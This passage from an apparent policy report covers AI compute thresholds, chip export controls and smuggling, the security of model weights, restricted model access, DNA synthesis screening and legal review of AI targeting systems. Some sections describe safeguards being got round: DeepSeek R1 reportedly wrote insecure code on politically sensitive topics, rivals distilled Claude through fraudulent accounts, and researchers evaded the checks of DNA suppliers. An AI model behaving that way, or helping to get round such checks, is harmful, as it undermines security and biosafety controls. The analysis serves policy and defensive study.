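The computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match the model in the example two years later with an eighth of the computation, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU's threshold.

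*Distillation*, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one, widens the gap by giving the small model much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. A model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens of such answers, would need 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of the EU threshold. New York's original bill also covered distilled copies of frontier models if the copies cost more than $5 million in compute, but the final law dropped that clause.

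A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more computation on each answer. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if the model in the example writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 500, it uses 200 times as much computation. It may then solve problems it would otherwise fail, even though its training total stays the same.

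Thresholds can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models cross a threshold that once marked the frontier, and regulators spend time on paperwork for products that nobody considers dangerous. California's legislators knew that their threshold was temporary. SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

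The simplest remedy is to let officials change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official could therefore keep ordinary models outside the law as chips improve, but could not extend it to a dangerous model that takes less computation to train.

Another proposal is to regulate developers by size. The FRONTIER Act would keep the 10²⁶ threshold for its basic duties and define its higher tiers partly by spending on AI. A "large" developer would have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would meet this test, although SB 53 would treat it as a small company. Spending is harder to disguise than the computation used for one model.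 But a laboratory that spent billions before earning anything would still fall outside the higher tiers, as would a small team with a good distilled model.

Regulating models by ability would be the most direct approach, since the danger comes from what a model can do. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A sensible design would use compute or spending to decide who must test their models, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. The Commission could then use its power to designate dangerous models that fall below its threshold, provided that the AI Office learns of them.

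### Does regulation slow innovation or help rivals?

The best-known estimate in this debate comes from the chief economist of the trade association CCIA, who calculated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them concern frontier developers, so even a correct total would be a poor measure of SB 53's cost.

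The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers better evidence that broad or unclear rules can keep products off the market. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen found in 2022 that after the GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and half as many new ones arrived. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing AI models from EU users, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its dispute with regulators was mainly over personal data.

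The frontier laws are much narrower. If compliance took 20 employees at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for the smallest company in California's top tier and far less for the leading developers, most of which already wrote safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect, and the pauses in OpenAI's training that summer followed from its own findings about cyberattacks. This doesn't show what would have happened without the law, but there is little sign of the feared slowdown. Mandatory audits and emergency suspensions would cost more, and nobody has good data on them yet.

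The concern about foreign rivals applies more to the American rules than to the AI Act. The AI Act covers any company that sells a model in the EU, so a Chinese developer's nationality gives it no advantage there, and in China it needs the regulator's approval before a public launch. The American threshold favours companies that trail the leaders. A foreign laboratory that trained the 7.2 × 10²⁵ model above could offer it in California without publishing a framework, while the leading American companies disclose theirs. But those companies may redact trade secrets and security details, which limits what a rival could learn.

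A law that binds every large developer in a market can also help careful companies, because they don't have to slow down alone. But the common duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only disclosure. If a company's framework permits it to release a dangerous model because a competitor has released one, both laws allow the release.

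## Restricting access to chips, models and dangerous materials

The EU and state laws set out what developers must test and report, but they do little to stop an attacker or a rival army from using what developers build. Denial means keeping what these people need out of their reach. Governments and companies have tried it with the chips that train and run models, with model weights, with the use of finished models, and with the synthetic DNA that someone could use to turn biological advice into a weapon. Rivals eventually build their own chips and models, so denying them access to these mostly delays them. Denial also shuts out some people who would have used the technology well.

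### Chips

An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed product abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list. An exporter checks whether its chip is listed, then considers where the chip is going, who will use it and for what purpose. If the rules require a licence, officials from several agencies review the application. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits. The rules also apply to many chips made abroad, because the United States claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology.

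BIS ranks chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a powerful previous-generation chip, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

**Sales to China.** The United States first restricted these chips in 2022. It loosened the rules in January 2026, after President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and said he would allow H200 sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and it may ship to China no more than half of what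 it has sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May that sales to these subsidiaries need a licence wherever they operate.

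Case-by-case review protects security only if officials feel free to refuse a sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records, released by a House committee, of the Nvidia and AMD chips BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips arrived.

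China then imposed its own limits, and by autumn Beijing was restricting licensed sales more than Washington was. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China admitted the first H200s in August under case-by-case import licences, while Chinese-made chips were taking over the market. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping and did not say why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since they imply $4,000 per chip and an H200 normally costs several times that. Most of the stored chips may belong to other quarters' sales, or the count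 may be wrong.

**Renting chips abroad.** A Chinese developer doesn't need to import a chip if it can use one in Malaysia over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that is meant to restrict such access. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres are counted together towards this limit. Existing providers may face restrictions if they don't obtain a licence by February 2027.

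In H200s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If those chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need more than a year to reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. The limit is therefore high enough for ordinary business customers and small research projects, but too low for training a frontier model in a reasonable time.

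The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies based in the United States can qualify for an exclusion. A Brazilian university may therefore have to wait for a licence to buy chips that an American cloud company can install nearby without one. This may be sensible if American companies are easier to police, but it also makes poorer countries more dependent on them. Cloud providers lose business too. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may still go ahead.

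**Smuggling.** SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. This is one firm's estimate, and there are no published smuggling figures to check it against. But few people now deny that the trade exists. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that even Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In March, US prosecutors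 had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*).

Investigators usually discover smuggling long after the chips have gone. They have to follow paperwork through several countries, and BIS has very few people for this work, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to have a way to detect whether someone has moved advanced chips illegally. The Commerce Department could choose on-site audits, statements from the owner or an electronic location check.

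An electronic check of a chip's location can rely on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, the H200's predecessor (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). Similar checks might one day help verify a treaty.

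The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says the company's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates it at about $12 million through 2031, excluding what companies would spend.

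Foreign customers may worry more about what else a tracked chip could do. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in another of its chips, after American lawmakers called for tracking. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says the text forbids kill switches and backdoors. But the clause it cites only rules out reading the Act as *requiring* them, which is weaker than a ban.

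The bill also has weaknesses as an enforcement tool. The committee's text describes the audits as "periodic". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly argues that at least some visits should be unannounced, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to hide a problem. The text also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. In November, Congress was considering whether to add the bill to its annual defence legislation.

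The evidence on whether export controls have slowed China is indirect, because nobody can observe a China without them. The best sign that the controls constrain Chinese companies is that these companies rent chips abroad and pay a premium for smuggled ones, which they would hardly do if domestic chips met their needs. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. China also has a much smaller share of the world's AI supercomputing power than the United States, which is consistent with the controls having an effect, although American companies' far higher spending on data centres could also help explain the gap.

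The best Chinese models are nevertheless only some months behind the American ones. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the original controls. Because chips were scarce, Chinese engineers had a reason to use them more efficiently and Beijing had a reason to favour domestic suppliers. Those suppliers still need foreign chipmaking tools, so controls on the tools limit how many good chips China can produce. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) promotes a bill to restrict these tools, and quotes the committee's chairman as saying that without them China "can't make their own chips". That is an exaggeration, given how many Chinese chips are already on the market.

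The controls have probably limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. Quantity still matters for security, because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model at once, for example to search for software flaws or plan military supplies. But the controls were meant to keep China several years behind, and they have not done so.

### Model weights

Chip controls are of little use if a rival can steal the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

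| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | $1 billion |

The jump from level 4 to level 5 is the hardest. Nevo and colleagues thought no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and require help from governments. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its security against criminal groups, but did not claim the measures would stop the most capable states.

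Because model weights are so large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves its secure network each day. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying the whole model would take at least 100 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Text takes up little space, so the same limit still allows more than two billion tokens of answers a day.

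Other protections have greater drawbacks. Requiring two people to approve access slows down the company's researchers, and keeping the weights on a few isolated machines makes independent study harder. A start-up may be unable to afford level 3. Theft is also hard to detect, because the victim still has the file after a thief copies it. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta found out because the leaker published the weights, but a spy would keep them secret.

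In January 2025 the US government introduced worldwide export licensing for the weights of the most advanced closed models, as described in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule did not apply to published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the chip rule of November 2026 formally removed the control on weights.

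**Open weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, hospitals can run it without sending records to a supplier, and countries that cannot train their own models can adapt it to their languages. Defenders can also use it on networks with no internet connection. But attackers can download the same weights without identifying themselves and remove the model's safeguards. The British warning of November 2026 lists cheap open models among the tools of AI-assisted attackers.

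Supporters of open models argue that regulators should consider only the harm these models add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this *marginal risk* and compares an open model with what attackers could already do using search engines and closed models. This is the right comparison for most uses, and the paper found that most studies of misuse had not made it. It is less reassuring for a model that is the first to cross a dangerous threshold, because there is no equivalent tool to compare it with and the developer cannot take the model back if its estimate is wrong.

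On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American dependence on Chinese open models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. They call this dependence a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

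Before the report appeared, advocates of open models had pointed out that a company running a Chinese model on its own servers need not send data to China, and can test and retrain the model. These measures protect against surveillance better than against sabotage, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planned this, but a buyer's ordinary tests would probably have missed it.

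A ban limited to power grids and federal contracts would protect the most sensitive systems with modest drawbacks. A general ban would hurt start-ups and researchers without stopping attackers from using the models. The two sides agree on American open models as the alternative. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who started a campaign for such models in 2025, argues that the United States should fund competitive ones because developers everywhere will build on whichever open models are best. These would reduce dependence on foreign models, but they would also give attackers another set of weights to modify, so they would still need testing before release.

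### Access to finished models

A developer that keeps its weights private can choose who uses a model and can revise that choice later. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called *Project Glasswing*, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

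The programme gave defenders a head start. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries with no access to Mythos. But attackers can learn about the flaw from the repair, so a clinic that takes months to update may be worse off for a while. An organisation with unusual or custom-built software gains nothing unless it gets access itself. Large American companies were best placed to be chosen, although small hospitals, volunteer programmers and poorer governments often have the weakest defences.

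Anthropic had an interest in presenting Mythos as extraordinary, so an outside assessment was useful. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The ability to exploit known flaws is most useful to someone attacking an unpatched system. Project Glasswing was mainly meant to find new flaws, so the evidence for the model's danger was stronger than the evidence for its defensive benefit.

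Seven months is also a rough estimate of how long restriction could help. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would have comparable models by about November 2026. Even sooner, at the start of September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A head start of this length is long enough to repair the most important software but far too short to replace the old systems in a country's hospitals or power stations.

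Anthropic made the technology widely available only two months later, on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It launched Claude Mythos 5 at the same time for approved users. The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

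This arrangement restricts legitimate users less than withholding the model from everyone. Most people never ask for anything the filters catch, and a security engineer who does can apply for approval. Deciding whom to approve is difficult. A bank can prove who it is much more easily than a freelance researcher in Nairobi, even if the researcher finds more flaws. If approval takes weeks, a defender may get it too late to respond to an attack. Approved use can also do damage, as it did when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off.

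Vetting has clearly failed when people the developer never approved get access to accounts. In autumn 2026, for example, attackers were using illegally resold access. A developer can close such accounts if it finds them. Users can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, using large numbers of accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's account, these rivals had obtained a useful part of the model's abilities without buying restricted chips or stealing the weights.

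### Synthetic DNA

Someone who learns biology from an AI model still needs physical material to make a pathogen. Companies sell laboratories custom DNA made from genetic sequences the laboratories send in, and they can screen orders to try to stop dangerous ones. Software compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and the company checks whether the customer is a genuine laboratory with a reason to want the DNA. If something looks wrong, an expert reviews the order and can ask questions, refuse it or alert the authorities.

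Supplier screening works whichever AI model gave the buyer advice, including an open model with its safeguards removed. It is also cheap compared with controlling chips, and most customers never notice it. It mainly burdens people who study dangerous organisms for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers, and scientists at little-known institutions, who may wait longer while a supplier on another continent checks who they are.

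Much of the industry screens voluntarily. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium put their share of the world's gene-synthesis capacity at about 80%. But a supplier that doesn't screen saves money and can deliver faster, and an attacker needs only one such supplier. This is a strong argument for a legal duty that covers every seller, yet governments have mostly relied on guidance and conditions on funding:

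- **United States.** A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would make screening a legal duty for suppliers.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but following it is voluntary.
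- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for companies that sell in the EU.

The American funding condition covers universities better than it covers private buyers, who may never apply for a federal grant. A duty on suppliers would cover both. It would also have to cover the makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories produce DNA themselves, since those laboratories don't order it from a supplier.

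Tests can reveal failures in screening before they lead to an outbreak. In an experiment reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, tried to evade the checks of 38 suppliers and order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of these, 36 suppliers sent the pieces, which were harmless on their own. The experiment showed that screening at the time was clearly inadequate against a skilled buyer, but it is weak evidence of how suppliers treat a careless one.

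AI can also weaken the comparison step, because design tools can propose proteins that work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested screening software against such designs on a computer, without making any of the proteins, and found that it missed many. They then worked with the software's developers on a patch, and the patched tools caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. The 3% they missed is a reason to keep checking customers as well as sequences. The patch also helps only the suppliers that install it, and where screening is voluntary, nobody can make the others do so.

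## Reviewing weapons and targeting software that use AI

A government that buys AI for its armed forces must find out whether they can use it lawfully. The rules for doing so are binding and much older than AI.

### What the law requires of a weapon

Many of the rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not among its roughly 170 parties. However, three of its basic rules also bind them as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as a legal duty:

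- *Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under the treaty, if they doubt whether a school is serving a military purpose, they must treat it as civilian.
- *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- *Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

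Software can help establish the facts needed to apply these rules, for example by estimating how many people are near a building. But no formula sets how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify, so proportionality also takes judgement. According to Bruun and colleagues, states negotiating over autonomous weapons agree that humanitarian law applies to the weapons and that people remain responsible for their use, but disagree on whether the law itself requires human control.

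These rules govern each attack, but Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. Only a minority of the treaty's parties are publicly known to conduct regular reviews. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

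A weapon is unlawful everywhere if nobody can direct it at a specific military target. Few AI systems will fail that test. A system is much more likely to be lawful to use in an empty desert but not in a town, so a yes-or-no review would be of little use.

### Reviewing a system that learns

A legal review of a rifle stays valid as long as the rifle's design stays the same. Software that learns from data can change with every update, and it can fail in a new place even if it hasn't changed.

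Suppose an army wants software that finds mobile missile launchers in drone video. The reviewers should start by defining the task and the setting. "Support targeting" is too vague to test, but a definition like "flag missile launchers in open desert by day" lets the reviewers list objects that look similar, such as fuel tankers and cranes, and the tricks an enemy might try. They also need to establish what happens after the software flags something, because there is time to correct an error if the software alerts an analyst, but there may not be if it sends a command to a missile.

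The next step is to test the software on images that its developers did not use in training. Suppose it finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 2% of other objects. If the drones film 10,000 objects and 100 of them are launchers, the software raises 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones (2% of the 9,900 other objects). So 69% of its alerts are wrong.

The error rates haven't changed since the test. Launchers are simply rare, so even a small error rate among the other objects produces more alerts than the launchers do. The same software performs very differently as the mix of objects changes:

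| Setting | Launchers | Other objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range with an even mix | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 2% |
| Whole search area | 100 | 9,900 | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| Smaller area picked by intelligence | 90 | 910 | 81 | 18 | 18% |

A manufacturer could truthfully report that 98% of alerts on the test range were correct, even if most alerts in the field were wrong. Reviewers therefore need a large amount of test data with a realistic mix of military and civilian objects. To show with 95% confidence that the software wrongly flags fewer than one civilian object in a thousand, they would need to test it on about 3,000 independent civilian objects without a single false alert.

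The table's last row shows why the review should also limit how the software is used. If other intelligence suggests where most of the launchers are, confining the search to that area cuts the false alerts from 198 to 18 without any change to the software. However, the army then misses 19 launchers instead of ten, and those launchers can kill people too. Other limits might cover how long the system may run, which kinds of target it may flag, and whether anyone may use it near a town.

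Operators then need training in how this particular system fails. An analyst with 288 alerts to sort benefits from knowing that most will be wrong and that fuel tankers cause many of the errors, and from having practised rejecting bad alerts in exercises. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is not much help.

Finally, the army has to review the system again after updates. Retraining the software to recognise a new launcher may make it worse at distinguishing older launchers from tankers, so testers should run the old test cases as well as new ones. Software that keeps learning during operations will differ from the version they tested. Freezing it between reviews prevents this but slows the response when an enemy changes its camouflage. A reasonable compromise is to allow small updates after they pass automated tests, and to require a full legal review when the kind of target, the region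 or the degree of human involvement changes.

### What a human check achieves

Human review can stop a false alert from becoming a strike. If officers approve all 90 correct alerts and catch 90% of the 198 false ones, they approve about 20 wrong targets, or 18% of all approvals. If they are in a hurry and catch only half, they approve 99 wrong targets, which is more than half of all approvals. Knowing that a human makes the final decision therefore tells us little unless we also know how many errors the human catches.

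Reviewing the 288 alerts would take 48 hours at ten minutes each, but only about an hour and a half at 20 seconds each. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) says that Israeli intelligence operatives reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds verifying some targets produced by Lavender, a system holding information on thousands of Palestinians. An expert quoted in the article said that Lavender was wrong in 10% of cases. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify terrorists, and no outsider has been able to audit the figures. But if they are roughly right, a list of 1,000 people would include about 100 mistakes, and 20 seconds per person is hardly enough to find them.

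People also tend to trust a machine's advice too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants caught 59% of the events the aid failed to flag, while people working without an aid caught 97%. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The participants were students, so the exact figures won't carry over to trained officers, but trained crews can also trust a machine too much. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew, after the system misclassified the planes as missiles.

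Training may help, but familiarity with AI can also make people trust it too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice from an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Giving army officers a one-hour introduction to a targeting system might therefore do more harm than good.

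A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each independently catches 90% of false alerts, only about two of the 198 get past both. But if both consult the same outdated map, they will make the same mistakes, and the second check will add almost nothing.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

Palantir, a data company, builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. One regional command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including satellites, drones and radar, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box on a map, and a person can confirm or reject the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target, and the user can order the strike and watch its effects on the same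 screen. Maven has also used Anthropic's Claude to answer questions and find patterns.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison includes no error rate, so it doesn't support CSIS's conclusion that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure the time available to review each target, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. RTÉ reported that Admiral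 Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said humans would always make the final decisions, but also that AI could turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds".

On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children; other counts exceed 170. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the school site. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

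Leaks so far point mainly to bad data. The school had once been part of a military base, and Klare reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, US maps did not show the change. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but military experts told Semafor that reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the target (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

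Officials have described this as human error rather than a failure of new technology. Other accounts attribute it to over-reliance on AI, and the preliminary assessment reportedly found that the school had been put on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. These explanations are compatible. An officer could have carefully checked everything on the screen and still approved the strike, because the fact that mattered was in a different database. To catch this problem, a review of Maven would have had to test not only how well it recognises buildings but also how old the underlying records were and whether the software warned users about their age.

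### Why targeting software often escapes review

The main US policy on AI in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Like most policies, it defines an autonomous weapon system by whether the weapon can choose and attack targets without human intervention. Maven doesn't meet that definition if an officer approves each strike. The directive also exempts autonomous cyber tools and any system that the Pentagon does not consider a weapon system, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported. A decision-support system can therefore shape thousands of strikes without the special review that an autonomous drone would need.

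Article 36 leaves more room for argument. Its phrase "means or method of warfare" can be read broadly to include software that helps choose what to attack, or narrowly to cover only the things that do the damage. Ministries also have practical reasons to prefer the narrow reading. They buy this software much as they buy office software, and it may be updated every few weeks. The same program may both track fuel deliveries and propose targets, and a legal office set up to review missiles may never hear about it.

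Human approval keeps these systems outside the definition, but it is often the weakest safeguard. The exemption makes sense if officers catch nearly every error, but if they approve almost everything, Maven differs very little in practice from a system that selects its own targets. Finding out which is the case would require the kind of testing from which these systems are exempt.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to the software that directs weapons, including any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This would be an improvement, but the proposed wording still refers to systems that can act "without further intervention by a human operator", so the Pentagon could argue that software requiring a click for every strike is not covered. It would be better to require review whenever a system's output can affect who or what gets attacked. That rule would cover Maven's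 target lists but not its fuel deliveries, and it would apply regardless of how carefully a person checks each strike before approving it.

Legal review of every update would slow updates down, and armies fear falling behind. China, Russia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States all use AI in targeting, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. Ukraine can't wait a year for a committee to approve a patch. But a ministry can run automated tests on an update overnight and keep legal review for updates that change what the software does.

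### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban these weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the original 2012 version did not contain that phrase. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions and again after changes. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before its use.

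The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through this process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The policy does at least require a named senior official to take responsibility for a decision, which is more than most countries' published policies do.

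One weak point is that the senior review isn't normally required for *semi-autonomous* weapons, which may attack targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the group. If they may, a weapon that avoided review because it was classed as semi-autonomous is choosing its own targets.

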